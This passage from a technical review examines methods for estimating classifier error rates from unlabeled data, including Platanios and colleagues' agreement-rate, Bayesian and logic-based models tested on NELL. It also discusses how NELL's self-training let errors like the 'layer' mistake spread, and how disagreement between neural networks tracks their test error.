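|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 91.25% | All are wrong on 0.6% of phrases | All are always right |
| One against three | 5% | The one is right half the time | The three are always right |
| Two against two | 3.75% | The two that say yes are right | Each side is right half the time |

These classifiers never accept a phrase wrongly, so a phrase belongs to the category if any one of them accepts it. The agreement rates don't record which classifiers accepted a phrase, and the method treats the majority's answer as correct. When three classifiers miss a positive and one finds it, the method counts one error instead of three.

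The reported averages could hide this kind of bias. If 11% of phrases were positives and each classifier missed 30% of them, the dependence score would be 8.1 and the true error rate 3.3%. The full method would estimate 2.8%, which is off by half a percentage point, about as much as in the NELL test, but underestimates the error rate by 15%. Many other combinations would also fit the published figures. Platanios and colleagues don't report how common positives were, so we can't check how much of the dependence came from rare categories and how much from misleading phrases that several classifiers got wrong.

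### Why the least dependent solution may be wrong

Every solution of the agreement equations fits the data equally well, so choosing the least dependent one rests on a belief about the classifiers. Platanios and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives are possible, such as minimizing the squares of the error rates to find the most optimistic solution. They also suggest assuming that two types of classifier, for example those based on spelling and those based on context, share errors to a similar degree in every category.

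In a variation on the earlier example, the three classifiers still have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, but the first two err together on 6% of inputs instead of 2%. A fourth classifier errs on 20% of inputs, independently of the others. The agreement rates are 0.82 for classifiers 1 and 2, 0.66 for 1 and 3, 0.74 for 1 and 4, 0.62 for 2 and 3, 0.68 for 2 and 4, and 0.62 for 3 and 4. No set of error rates fits all six if the errors are independent, which is evidence of shared errors. The pairwise shortcut gives the following solution.

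| Quantity | True value | Least dependent solution |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of classifier 1 | 10% | 5% |
| Error rate of classifier 2 | 20% | 15% |
| Error rate of classifier 3 | 30% | 32% |
| Error rate of classifier 4 | 20% | 23% |
| Joint errors of 1 and 2 beyond independence | 4 points | 0.3 points |
| Joint errors of 3 and 4 beyond independence | 0 | 1 point |
| Value of the objective | 0.0016 | 0.00016 |

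The method detects dependence but attributes most of it to the wrong pair. As with the covariances, results from four classifiers can show that one of two pairs shares errors, but not which one. Attributing the shared errors to classifiers 3 and 4 requires less dependence, so the method selects that solution, and the true solution scores ten times worse. A larger sample would not change this, because these agreement rates are already exact.

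Stronger dependence can be even harder to detect. If the classifiers are all copies of one classifier, the method estimates that they never err, as the three-classifier formula does. This is because an error rate of zero brings the objective to zero, while any other rate below 0.5 would require dependent errors.

Assuming weak dependence is still more reasonable than assuming strong dependence when developers have designed components to use different information, as NELL's developers did. The method also needs no labeled data, and in the brain test with eight classifiers its estimates came within a few percentage points of error rates based on reliable labels. But because the method prefers the solution with the least dependence, it tends to count some shared mistakes as correct answers when classifiers often make the same mistakes, which makes its error estimates too low.

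Labeling a few well-chosen inputs can expose part of the problem. In the rare-category example, the method assumes that whenever three classifiers disagree with the fourth, the three are right. A person who labeled 20 phrases with this three-to-one split would find the single classifier right on about ten. Correcting this would raise the estimated error rate from 3.1% to about 4.4%. The remaining 0.6 points come from phrases that all four classifiers get wrong, and finding those would require labeling phrases on which the classifiers agree.

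## Bayesian and logic-based successors tested on NELL data

The agreement-rate method requires a prediction from every classifier for every phrase, but NELL's classifiers sometimes make none, for example because a phrase lacks the features a classifier uses. The method also estimates error rates without determining which phrases are cities. In 2016, Platanios and colleagues replaced the agreement equations with a Bayesian model that infers the true labels together with the error rates and can handle missing predictions. A 2017 model adds logical relations between categories, such as the fact that no city is an animal.

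### True labels flipped at random

In the 2016 model, each category has an unknown share of positives $p$, and each phrase's true label $\ell_i$ is 1 with probability $p$. Classifier $j$ outputs the true label with probability $1 - e_j$ and flips it with probability $e_j$. This is the one-coin version of Dawid and Skene's model for two classes, with prior distributions added:

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(1,1), \qquad e_j \sim \text{Beta}(1,10).$$

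Beta(1, 1) gives equal weight to every value between 0 and 1, while Beta(1, 10) favors low error rates.

The model uses Gibbs sampling, an algorithm that repeatedly draws each unknown at random given the current values of all the others. To draw a label, it compares two weights:

$$\ell_i = 1:\;\; p \prod_{j \in \text{yes}} (1-e_j) \prod_{j \in \text{no}} e_j, \qquad \ell_i = 0:\;\; (1-p) \prod_{j \in \text{yes}} e_j \prod_{j \in \text{no}} (1-e_j).$$

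Suppose 10% of phrases are cities, and two classifiers with error rates of 5% accept a phrase while two with error rates of 20% reject it. The weight is 0.1 × 0.95² × 0.2² = 0.00361 for "city" and 0.9 × 0.05² × 0.8² = 0.00144 for "not a city". The first weight is larger, even though cities are rare, because the classifiers that accept the phrase are more accurate. The algorithm therefore labels the phrase a city with a probability of 71%.

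Once every phrase has a label, the algorithm counts each classifier's disagreements with those labels. A classifier with $m$ disagreements on $S$ phrases gets a new error rate drawn from Beta(1 + $m$, 10 + $S$ − $m$). The algorithm draws $p$ similarly, using the number of positive labels, then repeats the process. Platanios and colleagues discarded the first 4,000 rounds, kept every tenth round of the next 2,000 and averaged the results.

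The one-coin model assumes that classifiers make independent errors. Platanios and colleagues had rejected that assumption for NELL in 2014, so it is surprising that their next model returned to it. The new model uses the classifiers' actual answers, while agreement rates record only whether those answers match, but this helps little when a category is rare. Take the earlier example in which 10% of phrases are positive and each of four classifiers misses half of them but makes no other errors. The true error rate is 5%. The best-fitting one-coin model estimates about 3.2%, close to the 3.1% from the full agreement-rate method. It also estimates that only 3.2% of phrases are positive, because it treats nearly every two-to-two split as negative. A model with separate rates for missed positives and false acceptances would fit this example exactly.

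### How optimistic the prior is

Platanios and colleagues chose a Beta(1, 10) prior for the error rates to deal with the flip symmetry. This distribution has a mean of 1/11, or about 9%, and its most probable value is zero. The chance of an error rate above 0.5 is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand. The prior is much stronger than the assumption they describe, that more than half of the classifiers beat chance. With four classifiers, the prior probability that all of them beat chance is 99.6%.

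Compared with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 10) adds the equivalent of nine correct answers for each classifier. This has little effect in a large sample with known labels. A classifier with 600 mistakes on 20,000 phrases has an error rate of 3%, and the prior changes the average draw by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But with 28 mistakes on 92 examples, it lowers the estimate from 30% to 28%. The prior also determines which of the two flipped solutions is favored, however large the sample.

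### Sharing error rates between categories and classifiers

The simple model estimates every error rate separately. But the same four types of classifier work on all 15 NELL categories, so a classifier that uses verbs may be about equally reliable for rivers and cities. Two extensions let the model pool evidence in such cases.

The coupled model groups categories into clusters, and each classifier has the same error rate for every category in a cluster. Its prior over clusterings is a Dirichlet process, which does not fix the number of clusters in advance. A category joins an existing cluster with a prior probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. These probabilities are then weighted by how well each cluster's error rates fit the category's data. The hierarchical model also clusters classifiers, so the spelling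 classifier for rivers and the verb classifier for fruit can share an error rate.

In their 2015 report, Platanios and colleagues tested the models on the NELL phrases and the brain recordings, using either all the data or a random tenth of it. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true error rates.

| Method | NELL, all | NELL, 10% | Brain, all | Brain, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
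| Agreement rates, pairs only | 0.0059 | 0.0100 | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| Simple Bayesian model | 0.0029 | 0.0065 | 0.068 | 0.202 |
| Coupled model | 0.0031 | 0.0058 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.040 | 0.057 |

With about 20,000 phrases per category, each category ended up in its own cluster, and sharing made no useful difference. Sharing helped most in the brain test, which had only 924 examples per region, or 92 in the reduced version. The hierarchical model did worse than the coupled one there, probably because it had too many choices to fit with so little data.

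Platanios and colleagues motivate their work with an example in which eight of ten people agree on the answer to a question. If all eight belong to one political party, their agreement is weaker evidence than if one of them belonged to the other party. None of the three models can represent this difference. Two classifiers in the same cluster have the same error rate, but the model still assumes their errors are independent given the true label. Like the earlier methods, it would therefore estimate an error rate near zero for copies of one classifier.

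### Contradictions between categories

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach*, use contradictions between classifiers that answer different questions as evidence of error. Suppose one classifier accepts a phrase as a city and another accepts it as an animal. Nothing is both, so at least one of them is wrong. We can't tell which, and both are wrong if the phrase names a river. But if this happens on 3% of phrases, the two error rates must add up to at least 3%.

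Such contradictions can reveal shared errors that agreement rates miss. If all six city classifiers and all six animal classifiers accept the same phrase, the classifiers within each category agree perfectly, yet all six for at least one category are wrong.

The model uses two kinds of constraint. Mutual exclusion means that a phrase cannot belong to two particular categories at once, such as city and animal. Subsumption means that every member of one category also belongs to a broader one, as every bird is an animal. If the classifiers accept a phrase as both a city and an animal, or as a bird but not an animal, at least one of them is wrong.

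Many shared errors cause no contradiction. If every classifier mistakes certain rivers for lakes, the river classifiers reject them, the lake classifiers accept them, and the answers are consistent. Constraints can also flag correct answers as errors, because NELL classifies phrases and a phrase can have several meanings. "Buffalo" names both a city and an animal, so the city and animal classifiers may both be right to accept it. The model can treat constraints as soft, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

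Platanios and colleagues write that no previous approach had used logical constraints to estimate error from unlabeled data. This seems to conflict with their own 2014 paper, which describes work by Balcan and others that used disagreement together with an ontology, a system of related categories, for the same purpose.

### From logical rules to a convex problem

The 2017 model turns these ideas into rules about three quantities: a classifier's output on a phrase, $\hat f$; the phrase's true label in the same category, $f$; and the classifier's error rate in that category, $e$. The phrase's true label in a second category is $f'$. Under the four "ensemble rules", a classifier's output matches the true label if the classifier is not making an error and differs from it otherwise.

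All the quantities can take any value from 0 to 1. The model therefore needs versions of AND, NOT and IMPLIES that work for partial truth, which it takes from Łukasiewicz logic:

$$P \wedge Q = \max(P+Q-1,\,0), \quad \neg P = 1-P, \quad P \to Q = \min(1-P+Q,\,1).$$

Each rule then has a penalty equal to 1 minus its truth value.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ensemble: $\hat f \wedge \neg e \to f$ | $\max(0,\ \hat f - e - f)$ |
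| Ensemble: $\neg \hat f \wedge \neg e \to \neg f$ | $\max(0,\ f - \hat f - e)$ |
| Ensemble: $\hat f \wedge e \to \neg f$ | $\max(0,\ \hat f + e + f - 2)$ |
| Ensemble: $\neg \hat f \wedge e \to f$ | $\max(0,\ e - \hat f - f)$ |
| Mutual exclusion: $\hat f \wedge f' \to e$ | $\max(0,\ \hat f + f' - e - 1)$ |
| Subsumption (the second category lies inside the first): $\neg \hat f \wedge f' \to e$ | $\max(0,\ f' - \hat f - e)$ |

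Suppose a classifier gives a phrase a value of 0.9 for being a city, and the phrase's animal label is currently estimated at 0.8. The mutual-exclusion penalty is zero only if the classifier's error rate for cities is at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the error rate is currently estimated at 0.1, the penalty is 0.6. Raising the error rate to 0.7 or lowering the animal label to 0.2 would remove the penalty. But the same error rate applies to every phrase, so raising it would add penalties wherever the classifier is right. A single contradiction will therefore mostly change the label, though thousands of them will raise the error rate.

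The model looks for the labels and error rates that minimize a weighted sum of all the penalties,

$$\min \sum_k \lambda_k\, \phi_k^{\,r_k}, \qquad r_k \in \{1, 2\},$$

where $\phi_k$ is the penalty for one rule applied to one phrase and $\lambda_k$ is its weight. Unlike the 2014 objective, this one really is convex, because each penalty is the larger of zero and a linear function. A solver can therefore find a global optimum. NELL data can produce over a hundred million such terms, but many have a penalty of zero whatever the unknowns are, and the program omits many of these. It took about 10 minutes on a laptop, compared with about 100 for the hierarchical Bayesian model.

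Convexity has a drawback. If every label and every error rate is 0.5, all the penalties in the table are zero, whatever the classifiers' outputs. The rules alone therefore allow a solution in which every classifier performs at chance and every label is undecided. This is unavoidable for the ensemble rules, because flipping all the labels and error rates leaves their total penalty unchanged. In a convex problem, the midpoint between two equally good solutions, here 0.5 for every value, is at least as good as either.

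Two further rules prevent this outcome, $\hat f \to f$ and $\neg \hat f \to \neg f$, which together state that classifiers are right. Platanios and colleagues introduce them as an optional remedy for the flip symmetry, to be used with a small weight, but the algorithm in their preprint adds them for every observed output. These rules pull each label toward the classifiers' typical answer, so the model starts from something close to a majority vote. This may partly explain why the method worked well even without constraints, which two reviewers of their 2017 paper did not understand.

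One reviewer also asked how the weights and exponents were set, and another wrote that they could not reconstruct the method from the paper. Neither version of the paper gives the weights or exponents. The exponent affects the estimated error rates. Suppose a classifier disagrees with the inferred labels on a share $m$ of phrases, and all outputs and labels are 0 or 1. With squared ensemble penalties, the estimated error rate $e$ minimizes $(1-m)e^2 + m(1-e)^2$, which gives $e = m$, as it should. Without squaring, the sum is $(1-m)e + m(1-e)$, and the estimate is zero for any classifier that disagrees with the labels less than half the time.

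### Results on data with constraints

The main test used 553,940 noun phrases and six classifiers. The NELL-7 dataset has seven mutually exclusive categories: bird, fish, mammal, city, country, lake and river. NELL-11 adds broader categories, such as animal and location, so subsumption applies as well as mutual exclusion. The May 2017 preprint and the conference version report the same figures.

Those error figures are almost certainly sums of the six classifiers' deviations, not averages. In the conference version, Platanios and colleagues call their measure a "mean absolute deviation" but define it as a sum over classifiers, which they then average over categories. A second measure in the same table, which compares the estimated ranking of the classifiers with the true one, supports this reading. Majority vote scored 7.71 on NELL-7, which has to be a sum because even a completely reversed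 ranking of six classifiers moves each by only three places on average. If the error figure of 0.152 were an average, the estimates would be off by 15 percentage points, but Platanios and colleagues describe them as within a few percent of the truth.

| Method | NELL-7: sum | NELL-7: per classifier | NELL-11: sum | NELL-11: per classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.238 | 0.040 | 0.303 | 0.051 |
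| Agreement rates | 0.260 | 0.043 | 0.350 | 0.058 |
| Simple Bayesian model | 0.231 | 0.039 | 0.291 | 0.049 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | 0.229 | 0.038 | 0.324 | 0.054 |
| Logic model | 0.152 | 0.025 | 0.180 | 0.030 |

The majority-vote method treats the most common answer as the truth and counts how often each classifier differs from it. The logic model's estimates were 36% closer to the true error rates than majority vote's on NELL-7 and 41% closer on NELL-11. It also ranked the classifiers better, with scores of 3.71 and 4.77, where lower is better. The agreement-rate method scored 11.4 and 11.1, hardly better than the 11.7 that random rankings would average.

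The constraints probably caused much of this improvement, but Platanios and colleagues did not run the logic model on the same data without them, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The logic model also uses the probabilities that classifiers report. One reviewer suggested that this could explain its advantage on other datasets if the older methods reduced those probabilities to yes or no, and still considered the question open after the authors replied.

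Using probabilities also complicates the comparison. According to the author response to reviewers, true error rates were calculated by converting each probability to yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. A classifier that gives every positive 0.7 and every negative 0.3 therefore has a true error rate of zero. Its outputs are still 0.3 away from the true labels, and the logic model's rules push its estimated error rate toward 0.3.

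The paper does not explain where the true labels for half a million phrases came from. If they came from a knowledge base that already satisfied the same constraints, the test would favor a method that enforces them.

### The older NELL data and the majority vote

Platanios and colleagues also reran the 2014 test, with four classifiers, 15 categories and no constraints. The next table compares these results with the earlier ones.

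| Method | Earlier result | 2017 result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 0.0047 |
| Agreement rates | 0.0049 (2014), 0.0066 (2015) | 0.0260 |
| Agreement rates, pairs only | 0.0052 (2014), 0.0059 (2015) | 0.0263 |
| Simple Bayesian model | 0.0029 (2015) | 0.0060 |
| Coupled Bayesian model | 0.0031 (2015) | 0.0061 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | 0.0031 (2015) | 0.0253 |
| Dawid and Skene's model | – | 0.0708 |
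| Logic model | – | 0.0037 |

The 2014 method's deviation is more than five times as large as first reported. Neither version of the 2017 paper nor the published reviews mention this.

The table seems to use averages for this dataset and sums for the datasets with constraints. A change from averages to sums here would explain one difference from the 2015 results, since dividing 0.0260 by four classifiers gives 0.0065, almost exactly the 2015 figure. But the same division would turn the simple Bayesian model's 0.0060 into 0.0015, half its earlier value, and the hierarchical model's 0.0253 into 0.0063, twice its earlier value. The ranking scores in this part of the table also have to be averages. Majority vote scored 0.233, and if that were a sum averaged over 15 categories, the total would be 3.5 places, but ranks can only differ by whole places.

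The agreement-rate method's rankings also changed, from all correct in the earlier results to misplacing the classifiers by 0.48 places on average in 2017. Differences in the code, classifier outputs or set of labels could have caused this, but the papers don't show which.

Whatever the cause, these results weaken the case for the 2014 method. Its original score of 0.0049 is no better than majority vote's 0.0047, and the 2017 score, if correct, is far worse. Majority vote also estimated errors better than the agreement-rate method on NELL-7, NELL-11 and the brain recordings.

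The Bayesian models also do worse in the new table. In 2016, Platanios and colleagues wrote that the hierarchical model always outperformed its competitors, but majority vote now beats all three Bayesian models on the older NELL data. On a tenth of the data, where sharing was supposed to help most, the coupled model was off by 0.454, compared with 0.0064 for the simple model. A flip in about half of the categories would explain this. When error rates are low, a flipped estimate is off by almost 1, so flipping half of them produces an average near 0.5. The prior makes flipped solutions extremely improbable, but a Gibbs sampler that starts near a flipped solution may never leave it.

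Dawid and Skene's model did worst on the full dataset, with estimates off by 7 percentage points. Platanios and colleagues left it out of the charts in the 2016 paper because its errors were orders of magnitude larger than the other methods'. The model ranked the classifiers worse than random guessing, with an average displacement of 1.70 places against an expected 1.25. In the brain test, however, it beat majority vote, with an error of 0.044 against 0.057. The model's full confusion matrices should suit rare categories, where classifiers miss many positives and wrongly accept few negatives, so the poor result suggests that the algorithm reached a bad local optimum or that its two hidden classes captured some distinction other than membership in the category. Platanios and colleagues do not explain the failure and report no results for the model on NELL-7 or NELL-11.

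Majority vote's success on the older data also needs explaining. The 2017 table reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each method's inferred labels, which is 1 when every true member of a category ranks above every non-member. Majority vote scored 0.999 on the older data but 0.372 on NELL-7. A reviewer asked whether the 0.999 was correct and which dataset was closer to NELL's actual task. The score fell to 0.877 on a tenth of the older data, which is odd because majority vote learns nothing from the other phrases.

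A score of 0.999 could mean that the classifiers' combined votes separate members from non-members almost perfectly. It could also mean, as raised earlier, that the reference labels came from NELL's own beliefs, which NELL formed by combining the same kinds of evidence.

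## Whether the estimates could have warned NELL of drift

NELL's developers do not seem to have connected these estimators to NELL itself. The tests described so far ran outside the system, on stored outputs of its classifiers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), the final report to the US military agencies that funded the work, lists the estimator as a planned addition. In *Never-Ending Learning*, published in May 2018, Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues wrote that NELL did not yet have a component for evaluating itself, but would soon be able to estimate its accuracy. Mitchell and Talukdar (2019), in a conference tutorial with the same title, date the end of NELL's run to September 2018. There appears to be no public record that the team installed the estimator in the four months between.

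Nobody observed whether the estimates would have warned NELL of drift, a lasting fall in its accuracy. NELL had few other ways to detect drift. Mitchell and colleagues describe its ability to monitor itself as very weak, and mention that it kept searching for new countries after a year of finding no useful ones.

They are optimistic about the estimator in their overview. They cite the 2014 results, which the 2017 rerun did not reproduce, and describe NELL's classifiers as making nearly independent errors, although the classifiers had a high dependence score in 2014.

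### What people found when they checked NELL's beliefs

We know how NELL's accuracy changed because people checked its output. In 2010, Carlson and colleagues divided NELL's first 66 iterations, or rounds of reading and retraining, into three equal periods and judged 100 random new beliefs from each. They found that 90% of the new beliefs were true in the first period, 71% in the second and 57% in the third. The first drop is more than three times its standard error, so 200 labels were enough to detect it. Carlson and colleagues attributed the decline to NELL finding the easiest facts first and to its mistakes leading to more mistakes. Only the second of these is drift in the learner, and the samples don't show how much each contributed.

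Mitchell and colleagues later carried out a much larger audit. NELL's knowledge base, its stored beliefs, fully determines its state, so they could recreate earlier versions by retraining the components on saved copies. They recreated 12 versions between iteration 166 and iteration 1,026, which NELL reached in November 2016. Each version ranked its 1,000 most confident predictions for each of 18 categories and 13 relations (a relation links two phrases, such as a city and its country). For each version and each category or relation, people checked the top 10 predictions and 40 drawn at random from further down the list. Many predictions appeared in several versions, so people had to label only about 11,000 in all.

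Carnegie Mellon University reports that NELL's mean average precision, which is high when correct predictions rank above incorrect ones, rose from 0.30 to 0.55. NELL therefore improved overall, despite the early decline. The two results are compatible because the first version in the audit came 100 iterations after the 2010 samples ended.

Self-training accounts for only part of the improvement. People gave NELL 85,088 corrections in its first 802 iterations, many of them between iterations 100 and 177. The audit excluded predictions that people had given feedback on, but NELL's components could still learn from the corrections. The web pages also changed. All versions up to November 2014 read the web as it was in that month, while the versions from 2015 and 2016 each read the web as it was at the time.

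### The "layer" error and the retraining loop

An average over 31 categories and relations can hide a failure in one of them. More than 95% of NELL's 1,000 most confident predictions for rivers were correct, compared with fewer than half for authors in machine learning. NELL's category "sports team position" had many correct members, such as "quarterback" and "first base". But NELL had also become highly confident that phrases ending in "layer" name positions, so it accepted "defence layer" and "cloud layer". Mitchell and colleagues give this as an example of an error that spread because NELL learned from its own labels. They add that NELL had no easy way to detect that most such phrases are not positions.

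They do not explain how the error began, but the word "player" may have caused it. Mitchell and Talukdar list the word fragments that NELL's spelling classifier relied on most to recognize hotels, and none is longer than five letters. If the same limit applied to sports positions, the classifier would have learned the ending "layer" from a phrase ending in "player".

The error could spread because NELL's components shared one knowledge base. In each iteration, the components proposed beliefs to add or delete, and the Knowledge Integrator program accepted or rejected the changes. All the components except the image classifier, which had its own training procedure, then retrained on the updated knowledge base. In the 2010 version, the Knowledge Integrator could accept a belief from a single component if that component gave it a probability above 0.9. Less certain beliefs needed support from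 more than one component.

Suppose the spelling classifier is confident that "cloud layer" is a sports position. The phrase enters the knowledge base, and the component that uses surrounding words treats it as a correct example. That component may then learn that words typical of weather reports also surround sports positions. It could then accept "cloud layer" too, perhaps along with other weather terms, which would become new examples for the spelling classifier. Once both components have learned the mistake, their current outputs do not show that one learned it from the other.

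Carlson and colleagues found an error that two components shared during NELL's first 67 days. NELL had correctly accepted the belief that cookies are baked goods. From this, the component that learns text patterns learned that "are enabled in" follows the names of baked goods, presumably because of web pages about browser settings. It then proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The spelling classifier gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies", so NELL accepted the proposal. The two components shared the error even though they used separate views. The 2010 version never withdrew an accepted belief, though later versions could.

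### Two drifts from the same starting point

The three-classifier formula can detect a spreading mistake if the classifiers' errors stay independent. Suppose classifiers A, B and C each err independently on 10% of phrases. A then starts to misclassify every phrase in one tenth of the data, while B and C stay as accurate as before. A still misclassifies 10% of the rest, so its error rate rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, and its agreement rate with each of the others falls from 82% to 74.8%. Because A's errors are still independent of theirs, the formula correctly gives 19% for A and 10% for B and C.

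Now suppose that retraining teaches the same mistake to B, and then to C.

| Stage | True error rates (A, B, C) | Agreement rates (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Estimates (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 10%, 10%, 10% | 82%, 82%, 82% | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| A makes the mistake | 19%, 10%, 10% | 74.8%, 74.8%, 82% | 19%, 10%, 10% |
| A and B make it | 19%, 19%, 10% | 83.8%, 74.8%, 74.8% | 8.9%, 8.9%, 19.8% |
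| All three make it | 19%, 19%, 19% | 83.8%, 83.8%, 83.8% | 8.9%, 8.9%, 8.9% |

In the last stage, the classifiers agree on all of the affected tenth of phrases and on 82% of the rest, or 83.8% overall, which gives an estimated error rate of 8.9%. The true error rate has almost doubled, but a developer who saw only the estimates would conclude that the classifiers had improved slightly. A more widespread shared mistake lowers the estimate further. If it covered 30% of phrases, the true error rate would be 37% and the estimate 6.8%.

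The stage before that, when A and B share the mistake but C has not learned it, could do more harm. The formula then assigns the highest error rate to C, so a system that gave less weight to classifiers with high estimated error rates would rely more on A and B, which would help the mistake spread.

The estimates are a useful warning only while a single classifier is making the mistake. In NELL this period could be as short as one iteration, because a confident proposal from one component became training data for the others in the same round. An iteration took about a day at first and later averaged between two and three days. More classifiers would help only if some of them did not learn the mistake. If a fourth classifier drifted the same way, all six agreement rates would be 83.8%, and the pairwise version of the agreement-rate method would still estimate an error rate of 8.9%.

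The "layer" error would also have been hard to see because few phrases end that way. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 phrases are sports positions, and a classifier that accepts all of them starts to also accept 100 "layer" phrases. About 9% of its acceptances are now wrong, but its error rate over all phrases has risen by only half a percentage point. This increase is as large as the agreement-rate method's average deviation in its most favorable test on NELL. Comparing estimates from two dates would cancel out a constant bias, but retraining can change how often the classifiers err together, which would change the bias.

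Mitchell and colleagues recognize that a learner working alone can detect whether it is consistent but not whether it is correct. They still recommend making such a learner increasingly consistent, and NELL's training does this by pushing the classifiers for a category to give the same answer about each phrase. They leave open the question of when growing consistency guarantees growing correctness, and describe the 2014 estimator as one step toward an answer. In the table above, agreement rises from the first row to the last while accuracy falls.

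Mitchell and Talukdar describe two uses of agreement between classifiers that make independent errors and do better than chance. Two such classifiers can learn from unlabeled data by training to agree, and three are enough to calculate accuracy from agreement rates. Doing both with the same classifiers is risky, because training for agreement raises the agreement rates whether the classifiers settle on the right answers or on the same wrong ones. Separate views give little protection here, because "cloud layer", like the universities in the earlier example, has both a recognizable form and recognizable contexts.

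### Signals that could still respond

To detect a mistake that all the retrained classifiers share, developers need evidence that the retraining has not already influenced. NELL's logical constraints could supply some of it. If NELL had included a category for parts of the atmosphere, and treated it as mutually exclusive with sports positions, its classifiers might have put "cloud layer" in both categories and produced a contradiction. Mitchell and colleagues note that NELL learned categories better when it also had mutually exclusive categories to learn. They suggest adding categories for other fields of computer science, because many of the people NELL wrongly labeled as machine-learning authors worked in those fields.

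NELL used its constraints to decide what to believe. In the 2010 version, the Knowledge Integrator would not add a phrase to a category if the phrase already belonged to a mutually exclusive one. A false belief that arrived first could therefore keep out the true one, and the knowledge base would contain no contradiction. To use contradictions as a warning, developers would have to count them among the components' proposals, before the integrator removed them. The 2017 tests of the logic model suggested that contradictions can improve error estimates on a fixed set of outputs, but the tests did not track contradictions across successive versions of NELL.

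Developers could also keep one view out of the retraining loop. Suppose C never retrains on the knowledge base, so only A and B learn the mistake. The three-classifier formula would then wrongly report that C had become worse. However, developers who had measured C's error rate once with labels would know that it was 10%, and they could solve for A's directly:

$$e_A = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{2a_{AC} - 1}{1 - 2e_C}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{0.496}{0.8}\right) = 0.19.$$

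This requires C's errors to stay independent of A's, and C's error rate to stay the same on new data. NELL's image classifier may have come close to being such a view, since it had its own training procedure, but it covered only some of the categories. Mitchell and colleagues do not report using it to check the other components.

A frozen older version is easier to obtain, because a saved knowledge base is enough to recreate it. Disagreement between the old and new versions shows that the learner has changed, but not whether it has improved. Suppose the old version errs on 10% of phrases and the new one disagrees with it on 9%. The new error rate is 19% if every disagreement is a new error, but 1% if every disagreement corrects an old one.

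A few labels can tell these cases apart. When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let $d$ be the share of phrases on which the versions disagree, and $q$ the share of those disagreements in which the old version is right. Then

$$e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}} = d\,(2q - 1).$$

Mistakes that both versions make cancel out, so people need to label only a random sample of the disagreements. With $d$ at 9%, 50 labels would measure the change in the error rate with a standard error of at most 1.3 percentage points. The comparison would not detect a fall in accuracy if changed data affected both versions equally. Mitchell and colleagues had the recreated versions needed for such a comparison, but they graded each version's most confident predictions and did not report how often the versions disagreed. They also did not compare their audit with label-free estimates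 for the same 12 versions, which would have directly tested whether the estimator could track changes in NELL.

Fresh labels are the only signal shown to have worked on NELL, where the samples from 2010 revealed a decline within 67 days. Finding a mistake in a single category takes many more labels. If a tenth of a category's beliefs are false "layer" phrases, a person has to check 29 random beliefs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. NELL eventually had 293 categories and 461 relations, so checking all of them this way would take about 22,000 labels, or 60 hours at ten seconds per label. Carlson and colleagues proposed that a person spend 10 to 15 minutes a day helping NELL. At 15 minutes a day, one full check would take about eight months.

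Carlson and colleagues also suggested a quicker approach, asking people about the patterns NELL has learned. Answering whether "are enabled in" indicates a baked good takes only seconds and could prevent many false beliefs. They had not yet tried this with text patterns or word endings, but they did have a person review NELL's inference rules after every ten iterations. Each review took a few minutes, and the reviewer rejected 8% of the rules. A similar review of the strongest word endings for each category could have let someone reject "layer" as a sign of a sports position, since words with that ending don't usually name one.

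## Neural networks whose disagreement predicts their error on new data

NELL's developers gave its components separate views so that their errors would rarely coincide. Neural networks trained on the same examples share many errors, but their disagreement can be a good estimate of their error rate. Training a network involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so training the same network twice with different seeds produces two slightly different classifiers.

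*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that two such networks disagree on about as many test inputs as each one gets wrong. The table shows averages for networks trained on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

| What differed between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
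| Training pictures and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Two networks with an error rate of 34% could disagree on anything from 0% to 68% of inputs, so this near-equality is surprising. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported it in 2020 for networks trained on separate sets of examples, which requires twice as much labeled data. Jiang and colleagues showed that changing only the seed works almost as well and needs no extra labels. Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between networks that differed in width, depth and batch size.

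### Calibration in place of independent errors

The disagreement rate can equal the error rate only if the networks often err on the same inputs. For two yes-or-no classifiers with the same error rate $e$, the identity from the start of this reference gives a disagreement rate of $2e - 2e_{12}$. This equals $e$ only if $e_{12} = e/2$, so each classifier must err on half of the inputs the other gets wrong. At an error rate of 10%, both err on 5% of inputs. If their errors were independent, both would err on only 1%, and they would disagree on 18%. Applied to three networks with 10% error and 10% pairwise disagreement, the three-classifier formula would estimate an error rate of only 5.3%.

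Jiang and colleagues derive the equality from calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. They consider the ensemble of networks that would result from training with every possible seed. The ensemble's probability for an answer is the share of runs that give that answer. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all inputs where a share $q$ of the runs give a particular answer, that answer is right for a share $q$ of those inputs.

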